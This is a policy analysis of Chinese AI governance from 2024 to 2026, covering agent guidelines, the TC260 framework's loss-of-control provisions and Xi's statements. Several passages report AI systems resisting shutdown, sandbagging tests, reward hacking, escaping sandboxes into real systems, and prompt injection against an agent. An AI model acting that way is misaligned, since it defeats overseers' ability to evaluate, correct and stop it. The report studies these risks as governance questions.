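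A CAC official gave the reasons in an interview that Sinocism translated as *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official attributed privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control over behaviour (行为失控) to agents' high autonomy and wide permissions. In the same answer, the official repeated a State Council target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, so the CAC has to restrain a technology that the government wants most people to use.

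Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation of the three agencies' guidelines, with commentary. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization and decisions an agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and has the final say, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorized. An office agent might sort email on its own but need permission to pay an invoice. The guidelines don't specify which actions belong in which group, leaving that to later rules or to developers.

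This is more specific than the 2021 ethical norms, which gave the right to halt an AI system to "humans" in general. But an agent can take many steps before its user looks at the screen, so the user's final say may come too late to stop a payment. The agencies addressed this partly by calling for built-in rules and behavioural guardrails, and for verifiable records of what agents do in important settings.

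They also want better tools for discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the translated text, this aim appears in a passage on research and development, beside items on testing and deployment software. It has no deadline, pass mark or penalty, so a developer does not break a rule merely because its agent cannot recover from an error. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the aim more strongly, as a requirement on developers.

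The agencies planned stricter controls for sensitive sectors and key industries. In these areas, the CAC and the sector's regulator would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves. Recalls, already used for cars and appliances, would go further than the chatbot rules, which let regulators suspend a service. But the guidelines make these measures subject to existing laws and standards, so the agencies still need binding rules to apply them widely.

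Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated. They argue that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit computing power, spending and access, and can shut a system down. This argument is sound as long as the limits hold, but access limits are software, and a capable model may find a way around them. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

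More guidance followed within weeks. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a list of new rules, includes a TC260 guide to the ethics and safety of AI applications, issued on 19 May. It also includes eight technical guidance documents on connecting agents to one another, which the state standards authorities approved three days later.

### Testing, certification and a national AI law

On 29 June 2026 the State Council held an executive meeting on AI. According to Xinhua, it called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for safety supervision that adapts to change and varies with the risk. It also called for very large computing clusters and faster commercial use of AI.

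Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, interpreted the meeting in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) as a sign that Beijing was preparing to "gate model releases". That is plausible, though the official summary does not mention releases, and China already gated the release of public chatbots. A certificate based on a model's abilities or an agent's conduct would be new, as would one that a developer needed before using a model internally. The State Council did not specify what the tests would measure or who would run them.

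Officials have also promised a general AI law. At the end of July a spokesman for the planning agency said it would speed up work on the law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, also of the agency, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin noted in its report that China still had no unified national law on AI. The legislature ended a session on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws adopted at that session, which covered corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. The legislature's main decision on AI was to ratify an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization.

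One reason for the delay is that officials do not want to slow the industry. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times that China does not want "hard law" to weaken companies' incentives to innovate. The lawyer Alice Zhu, who has represented Alibaba, said in the same article that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft rules. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to revise than law, which suits a product as new as agents, but it gives regulators less to enforce.

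| Measure | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI | In force 2022 to 2023 | Binding on companies |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding on companies |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding law, with duties mainly for the state |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Guidance; filing, testing and recalls depend on other rules |
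| TC260 ethics and safety guide; technical documents on connecting agents | May 2026 | Guidance |
| State Council meeting on testing and certification | June 2026 | Political direction to ministries |
| General AI law | None by early November 2026 | In preparation |

### Political order and technical safety

The binding rules fit the view that China's main concern is political order. A service must file because it can influence the public, and the list of banned content begins with threats to the state and the socialist system. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the New York Times that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection than a new Californian law does. The exemption for unreleased models is stronger evidence than the slogans. A dangerous model can damage its developer's own systems, or help an insider attack someone else's,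 before the public uses it. Regulators mainly worried about such harm would have little reason to exempt internal use.

The rules protect more than political order. Those on wages, addiction and consent to face editing protect people from companies. In December 2025 officials proposed requiring companion chatbot companies to monitor users' emotions and intervene when someone showed signs of self-harm. Regulators also slowed approvals of self-driving systems after three students died in a March 2025 crash of a Xiaomi car that was using assisted driving. The ethics review rules combine political and physical safety in one procedure. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, requires review committees to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

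The argument that China has also built tools for technical safety is based on its existing system of regulation. The CAC knows which companies offer public models, can demand information about how those models work and can withhold approval until a model passes a test. Companies are used to keeping question banks, correcting models after a failure and reporting illegal output. Regulators could test for other dangers by adding questions about making weapons, or tasks that check whether an agent stops when told to. TC260 took a small step in this direction in its 2024 chatbot standard, which advised developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but set no test for these abilities.

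Some of the testing regime for chatbots would be hard to apply to agents. A tester can judge a chatbot's answer to a political question in seconds, but an agent may misbehave only after hours of work, or only when it has access to real accounts. Companies can also assess their own systems, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to choose easy tests. The agent guidelines propose third-party testing, which would help if regulators made it compulsory for the riskiest systems.

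Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The CAC can order such a company to suspend its chatbot, but copies of the model will keep running on other people's computers, in China and abroad.

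## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers two problems that the binding rules mostly do not address: agents that act against instructions, and open-weight models that no regulator can recall. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua, a state academy for internet research, the CAC's data and technology centre, and several companies helped draft version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, so regulators may measure companies against a framework that those companies helped write.

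### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and the computers that run them. Application risks come from people using AI badly or maliciously. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 names AI escaping human control as the extreme case. The official English text of Framework 3.0 calls this class both "secondary" and "derivative".

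TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Loss of control is the last risk it lists, under the ethical risks of applying AI and just after changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. Geopolitechs attributes the derivative class to Version 1.0, but the 2024 text does not contain it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng dates that class to Version 2.0 in a television interview, which China Daily published in English as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

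In version 3.0, TC260 lists loss of control under all three risk classes. AI escaping human control is a derivative risk. A model refusing instructions or hiding its abilities is an inherent risk, listed alongside hallucination. An agent starting an unprompted cyberattack is an application risk. The classification affects who has to act, because developers can look for flaws in a model before releasing it, while users and regulators usually deal with the ethics of its use afterwards.

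### Loss of control in the three versions

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future danger | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI improves itself faster than people can foresee or control |
| Behaviour already seen | None listed under this risk | A future scenario | Some models refuse shutdown, hide abilities or break out of tests |
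| Governing principle | No separate principle | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, with agents as a prominent concern |
| Human control | A duty of users in key sectors | Humans keep the final decision at critical stages | AI always remains under human control |

The official English version of Framework 1.0 is blunter than the Chinese. In English, TC260 wrote that "there is a risk" of AI doing these things and "attempting to seize control from humans". In The Straits Times' translation of the Chinese, TC260 wrote that future AI doing these things could not be ruled out, and that this would create a risk of AI competing with humans for control.

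TC260 ended version 1.0 with a table that matches every risk to a remedy. The technical remedy for loss of control is emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety or health. The framework also advises users in these sectors to keep AI under human authorization and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. These measures would help a hospital whose diagnostic software fails, but they would do little about a model that copies itself out of the company that trained it.

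Another measure in version 1.0 could have applied to such a company. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, and requiring safety protection throughout their life cycle, including development. It gave no figure for the threshold. Under the CAC's rules, whether a chatbot must be filed still depends on the service's influence over the public.

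In version 2.0, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. Periodic testing would offer little protection, since a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. A commentary on the CAC's website described the new principle on preventing loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival and development. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 also asked for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology cited by Sheehan and Singer, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in 2.0.

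By 2026, TC260 no longer treated the acceleration as hypothetical. In the preface to version 3.0, it writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

A box in the chapter on inherent risks gives three examples of unexpected behaviour. Some models tampered with a shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or disguised their actions, to get a better assessment. In the third example, models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real external systems.

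TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model or developer, which makes them hard to check. The third example resembles a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents were responsible. Chinese companies also go unnamed, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a British test sandbox the month before TC260 published version 3.0.

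The second example poses a problem for the Framework itself, because much of its approach relies on evaluation. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities learns little if the model recognizes the test and hides them. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluation.

The principle on loss of control ends with the demand that AI remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The science ministry's experts had already made this demand in the 2021 ethical norms. As in 2021, the wording does not specify which humans should have control. TC260 lists laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means of maintaining it.

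China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 contains nearly the same list, but its only examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI. The plan has far more authority over ministries than the Framework does. It requires officials to prepare for AI emergencies, but contains no instruction to prepare for a model that resists shutdown.

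### Shared rules on catastrophic risk

Before setting out its five principles in 3.0, TC260 calls for active study of "consensus rules" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it proposes no text, deadline or list of forbidden abilities. The same paragraph makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

The principle on cooperation names the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards. In version 1.0, TC260 had supported a new institution within the United Nations. Neither version explains how governments would check whether others were following the rules. Verification would be difficult because a company can train a dangerous model in a data centre that foreign inspectors never see.

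Scientists have gone further than TC260. At a dialogue alongside the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also reports that Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of losing control over AI that recursively improves itself. TC260 described the same danger in its preface fourteen months later.

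The newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses the "self-accelerating" warning and argues that China and the United States should slow their race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such channels would be easier to set up than catastrophic-risk rules and could provide the evidence those rules would need.

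### Countermeasures and grading

TC260 divides the technical countermeasures in version 3.0 of the framework into those for flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. The framework then covers government policy and gives guidance for developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. A company involved in several of these stages would have to follow the guidance for each.

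CCTV News described the approach as "walking on two legs", with technology and management as the two legs. The technical side includes testing systems for safety, identifying generated content, and tracing what a system did. On the management side, companies should have internal rules and emergency procedures that let them detect, locate and deal with problems. Safety requirements should apply from the design of a product until the company withdraws it.

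Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that testing should change with the technology and the setting, and that emergency tests should supplement assessments at each stage. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review cases and make spot checks. The outside checks could deter companies from choosing easy tests if regulators have the staff and technical skill to repeat hard ones.

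Some of the necessary tests are not yet routine. Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails (the filters and limits meant to stop harmful behaviour). This is an unusually direct admission from the drafters, since Wang's centre also worked on 3.0. Without a reliable test of guardrails, a regulator cannot verify a developer's assurance that its agent will stay within set limits.

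TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under supervision and regulators tolerate some mistakes. These are legal arrangements, unlike the technical sandbox that Kimi K3 got around, and a company may need both kinds to test a risky agent.

The strictness of the measures should depend on the grade of the risk. TC260 introduced grading principles in 2.0 and gives them an appendix in 3.0. The grade depends on three factors:

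- the setting in which people use the AI
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of its use

The same model could therefore receive a low grade for summarizing meetings and a high grade for helping to run a power grid. Sheehan and Singer judged the 2.0 version high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 expected each sector's regulator to adapt it. Financial and transport regulators could grade similar systems differently.

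Grading works less well for loss of control. A very capable model that a company is testing internally may have few users and no sensitive application, so two of the three factors would point to a low grade, and the model's level of intelligence would have to outweigh them. A model that performs badly on purpose could lower its grade on that factor too.

### Agents in version 3.0

In early 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and online accounts. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that manipulate OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on the social network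 Xiaohongshu. AI Safety in China credits the episode with bringing agent safety into mainstream policy.

TC260 puts agents first among the application risks in version 3.0 and divides their dangers into four kinds. An agent may have too many permissions or use stolen credentials. It may misunderstand a goal, or an attacker may hijack the goal. The tools it calls may contain malicious code. Its memory may be wrong, poisoned or stolen. These dangers can combine. For example, an office assistant could read a web page with a hidden instruction, store the instruction in its memory, and send out confidential files a week later using a permission it never needed.

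None of that requires an AI with aims of its own. Under cybersecurity, TC260 does consider a closer case, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules and attacks another system because the attack helps it finish. A person sets the aim, but the agent chooses a means that the person never approved. TC260 says serious cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

The second appendix, a nine-page risk management framework for agents, is the longest of the three. It followed a 90-page TC260 research report on agents, which identified 11 security threats. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the research report focused on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also included limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people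 to intervene. The agent guidelines of May 2026 call for similar controls.

A limit on autonomy and an intervention mechanism protect against different failures. If an agent can spend only 100 yuan without approval, an error costs little even when nobody is watching. A stop button helps only if someone notices the error in time and the agent stops.

### Export controls, closed models and open models

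Two entries under inherent risks in 3.0 have as much to do with China's position in the AI industry as with how models behave.

One risk listed in version 2.0 is losing access to chips, software, tools and services. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain. It made almost the same accusation in version 1.0, but did not mention services. The remedies in version 1.0 were open-source technology, jointly developed chips and more varied suppliers. This is control in the sense of *zizhu kekong*. The entry also has some technical basis, because a sudden loss of software updates can make a running system less safe.

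In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 also instructed Chinese companies providing models abroad to comply with export controls. By late October 2026 China had introduced new AI export controls. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* (2026) that these would not end the release of open-weight models.

The other entry concerns closed models, which only their developers can inspect. TC260 objects that the vendor alone designs the safety mechanism, its rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit it, and users cannot adjust it. It also says closed models judge context poorly. Hugging Face's experience investigating the July intrusion supports this last point. It found tightly restricted American models less useful for the forensic work and used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

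Outside audits would help people control how a closed model behaves, whoever made it. But the entry also serves the goal of controlling supply, because the closed models that worry Chinese officials most are American. The Straits Times reports that the day before TC260 released version 3.0, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure.

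TC260 also criticizes open models, because users can remove or weaken their safeguards and a developer cannot repair every copy. This partly contradicts the complaint about closed models, since users who can freely adjust a safety mechanism can also switch it off. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from open and foundation models to products built on them, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. According to CCTV News, TC260 went further in version 3.0 and prohibited certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models.

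Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models. They would place the most capable models, those that could pose serious threats if used maliciously, in the highest of three tiers. They think open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

| Entry in version 3.0 | Sense of control it serves |
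|---|---|
| Models that refuse instructions, deceive testers or take permissions | Behaviour of AI systems |
| Agents with excessive permissions or hijacked goals | Behaviour of AI systems, through those who grant permissions |
| Malicious prompts that lead a model to produce illegal content | Information and social order |
| Closed models that outsiders cannot audit | Behaviour of AI systems; supply, if the vendor is foreign |
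| Open models whose safeguards users can remove | Behaviour of AI systems |
| Foreign export controls | Supply of technology |

### Legal force and the standards that follow

Because the Framework is guidance, a recommendation in it becomes an obligation only when a regulator or lawmaker writes it into a rule or makes meeting a standard based on it a condition of approval. Wen thinks following the Framework will also help companies win users' trust.

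Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, although the official English translation and the references to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative suggest a mainly foreign one. Their evidence was that TC260 released 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of the UN meetings a week later, and that 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within a year.

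On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, a subject previously covered by a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing one another's test results.

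TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, are more modest:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organizations' AI security
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Loss of control is not a separate item, though standards on agents and guardrails could cover part of it. Five months before version 3.0 of the framework came out, TC260 had also not updated its January 2025 plan for AI standards, which follows version 1.0. The standards therefore did not yet fully reflect version 2.0.

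Some legal scholars want to put the duty into law. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group has outlined a new edition of its model law that would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control.

### Testing by state-backed institutions and Concordia AI

The China AI Safety and Development Association does no testing of its own, according to Singer and colleagues, so it cannot by itself supply the measurements that TC260's grading requires.

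CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is one of the main state-backed testers. In February 2026 it extended its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields, along with agents and particular industries. Its published results were much narrower, covering only hallucination and the security of coding models in 2025, and agents that run on users' devices in early 2026. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, as one would expect from an industry that has filtered content for years but only recently begun to restrict what AI systems do.

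CAICT does not name the models in its results, so buyers cannot use the results to choose a safer product. In a January 2026 report on industry practice, CAICT acknowledged that AI safety defences were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. TC260's report of actual shutdown refusals in 2026 weakens that reasoning, although the reported cases fall well short of an AI seizing power.

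The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more about how dangerous abilities arise. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), its researchers studied cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They followed the "AI-45° Law", their term for the idea that safety should advance at the same pace as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

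Their findings bear directly on the Framework's remedies. Flawed examples in training data can make a model more deceptive, so the researchers recommend keeping the proportion of such examples as low as possible. They also found that some agents that change their own behaviour over time gamed their reward, scoring well without doing the intended task, or reused unsafe tools. Safety reminders and instructions in the prompt gave only superficial protection, so a developer who relies on them does not have much control over the agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interaction with other agents did not appear to make agents less safe.

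Zhou's two positions give the laboratory a way to get its tests into national standards, but TC260 is not obliged to adopt them.

Concordia AI does its own monitoring of frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

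### What Chinese companies promise and publish

Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety through the AI Industry Alliance in early February 2026. Like the Framework, the commitments are voluntary. The alliance has also collected good practice from cloud providers and tested the security of their platforms. Controls at cloud providers are useful because each provider can limit the access of many customers' agents at once.

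The clearest case of a Chinese developer changing a release for safety reasons involves Z.ai (Zhipu). In August 2026 the company said that its new model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so any safety decision has to come before the release. The benchmark result also served as advertising, and companies have more reason to publish results showing that a model is powerful than results showing that it hides its abilities from testers.

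Other developers have begun to address specific risks. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had limited Kimi's offensive cyber abilities, and described how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking in agents.

That month ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a department for model alignment and preparedness in its AI research unit, Seed. The department's task is to keep models aligned with human intentions and within safety constraints. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that Seed would be the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. ByteDance sought to recruit ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

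## What Xi Jinping and the central leadership say about control

Xi Jinping and the central Party bodies have written much less about AI risks than TC260 has, but ministries and provinces must act on what the leadership writes. The leadership changes its wording slowly, so analysts treat a new word, or an old one in a more prominent place, as a possible change of policy.

| Document | Safety phrase | What the leadership asks for |
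|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Developers make AI more explainable, predictable and traceable |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" | A system of supervision |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" | Faster work on laws and ethics rules; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
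| Global Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" | Risk grading, testing and shared threat information in all countries |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "full AI lifecycle risk management" | Stronger algorithm registration and security assessments; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | "always under human control" | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; measures against loss of control |
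| Opinions on new quality productive forces, October 2026 | 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable") | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, while AI spreads through industry |

### The wording from 2023 to early 2026

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi made developers responsible for keeping AI under human control, which the 2021 ethical norms had already called for, and for making it possible for others to review, monitor and trace it. He addressed the Initiative to other governments, so it contained no direct orders to Chinese regulators.

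At the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, the Committee addressed Chinese officials and asked only for supervision of AI *anquan*, leaving out "reliable" and "controllable". The translation in the table is the one Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI use in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025).

At the April 2025 study session, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", in CSET's translation of the official summary. Wagner and Zhou believe no Chinese leader had called AI risks unprecedented before. They also point out that the summary has a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents usually have a sentence or two. The measures in the summary were less new. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. The leaders had also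 already used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" at their first study session on AI, in October 2018.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since then. The summary does not mention language models, agents or superintelligence, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for work on computer vision. But three months later Zheng publicly warned about losing control over AI that improves itself, so the choice of lecturer now looks like weaker evidence of indifference than it did in April 2025. Scott Singer read the same summary as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that time, and as a sign that regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou doubted that it would speed up rules much, since the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. The general AI law has since been delayed, which supports their view.

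China released the Global Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The full text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), invites governments, companies and research institutes to study risks promptly, sort them by type and severity, test AI systems and make AI services traceable. It repeats Xi's "unprecedented risks and challenges" and adds fairness to the usual three adjectives, but does not mention human control or loss of control. The added word probably has more to do with developing countries' access to AI than with how AI systems behave, since much of the plan covers infrastructure and training for those countries.

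Xi raised loss of control at another Politburo study session in January 2026. In DigiChina's forum on his July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati describes his January remarks as a warning about future technologies in general. He was speaking mainly to China's own leaders in January, which matters for interpreting the July speech.

The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 has far more on AI safety than the previous plan, which only briefly mentioned safety technology. Its "full lifecycle" risk management could cover a model while its developer is still training it, which the CAC's chatbot rules do not. The leadership also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development" in the plan. The newsletter AI Safety in China found no earlier use of the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in a major national policy document, apart from a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. It cautions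 that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general AI", which does not imply a machine that matches people at everything, as the English term does.

Premier Li Qiang called for "improving AI governance" in his annual work report at the same legislative session, the first time the report had included such a call. The planning agency promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said more plainly than most of the leadership that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people", but he did not specify which people.

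### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi first attended the World AI Conference in person in July 2026. Arcesati notes that Xi's most detailed earlier speeches on AI were to the Politburo. This time the government published the full text of his speech in two languages.

Near the beginning of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) asked the audience how people can get along with machines that think, how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries keeps widening. The first question is unusual for a Chinese leader because it treats the machine as something people have to live with. A few minutes later, however, Xi called AI a "trusted tool" (可信工具). People do not ordinarily have to get along with a tool, and Xi did not reconcile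 the two descriptions.

He then made four recommendations, on innovation, risk, culture and global governance. The second, on risk, is one paragraph long. Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI, two of the three classes of risk in TC260's Framework. He did not name the third, application risks, but covered much of it by asking for measures against abuse and malicious use. He or his speechwriters evidently knew the Framework's vocabulary, but Xi gave no examples, so it is largely unclear which flaws worried them.

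Xi proposed nearly the same remedies he had given the Politburo in April 2025, to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He ended the paragraph by urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American export controls. He was therefore defending China's access to technology as well as discussing control over AI systems.

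Near the end of his remarks, after listing Chinese offers to developing countries, Xi called for constantly improved measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi used the term specifically about AI. Xi did not say who would lose control or of what, and Chinese officials use the term loosely.

The officials who summarized the speech did not treat this sentence as a main point. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026) includes the demand for human control but omits loss of control. Xinhua's Chinese news report also omits it. The sentence was not hidden, since it appears in the full text in both languages. But a provincial official who read only the news report would have missed the words that most interested foreign specialists.

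### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

Xinhua also published the official English translation, Xi (2026), in *Full text*. It reads smoothly but departs from the Chinese in several places relevant to safety. The translations below are more literal, as is the version of the opening published by the newsletter Sinocism, Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

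| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考 | when machines begin to think | "thinking machines" |
| 治理如何跟上 | how can governance keep up | "through adaptive governance" |
| 推动构建 | promote the building of | "put in place" |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight to development and safety | "great emphasis on safety and security" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
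| 越是一日千里 ... 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

Two of the changes make Xi sound more committed to safety in English than in Chinese. In Chinese he gave development and *anquan* equal weight, a standard formula that is as much a reassurance to industry as a warning. The English mentions only an emphasis on safety. It also uses "put in place", which is firmer than the Chinese request to promote the building of legal and technical systems.

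The Chinese wording on loss of control is stronger than the English version. In the Chinese, Xi tied how fast safeguards should improve to how fast the technology advances, so safeguards that improve more slowly than the models would fall short, although he did not say how to measure either rate. A developer could satisfy the English version by making small improvements at any pace.

A translator probably replaced "reliable" with "secure" to cover both meanings of *anquan*, but the change removes the adjective closest to an engineering requirement. A reliable system does its job consistently, which a tester can measure without considering whether the system threatens the state.

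### The chair's statement and the World AI Cooperation Organization

As chair of the conference, China issued a statement that covers safety in more detail than Xi's speech. According to the text published by Xinhua, leading AI companies should develop AI prudently, fit large models with the necessary guardrails and safely deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Developers of agents should also define what an agent may decide, limit its behaviour and keep a record of what it does. In a point about terrorists, extremists and organized crime, China called for international arrangements for crisis control and emergency response. Unlike Xi's speech, the passage on frontier models puts responsibility on the companies that build them. A chair's statement does not bind the other participants.

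During the conference, governments signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organization devoted to AI. Its stated purpose is to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster and improve their ability to invent, use and govern it. The organization's principles are equality, mutual benefit, and respect for the UN Charter, national sovereignty and the diversity of civilizations; they do not include safety or controllability.

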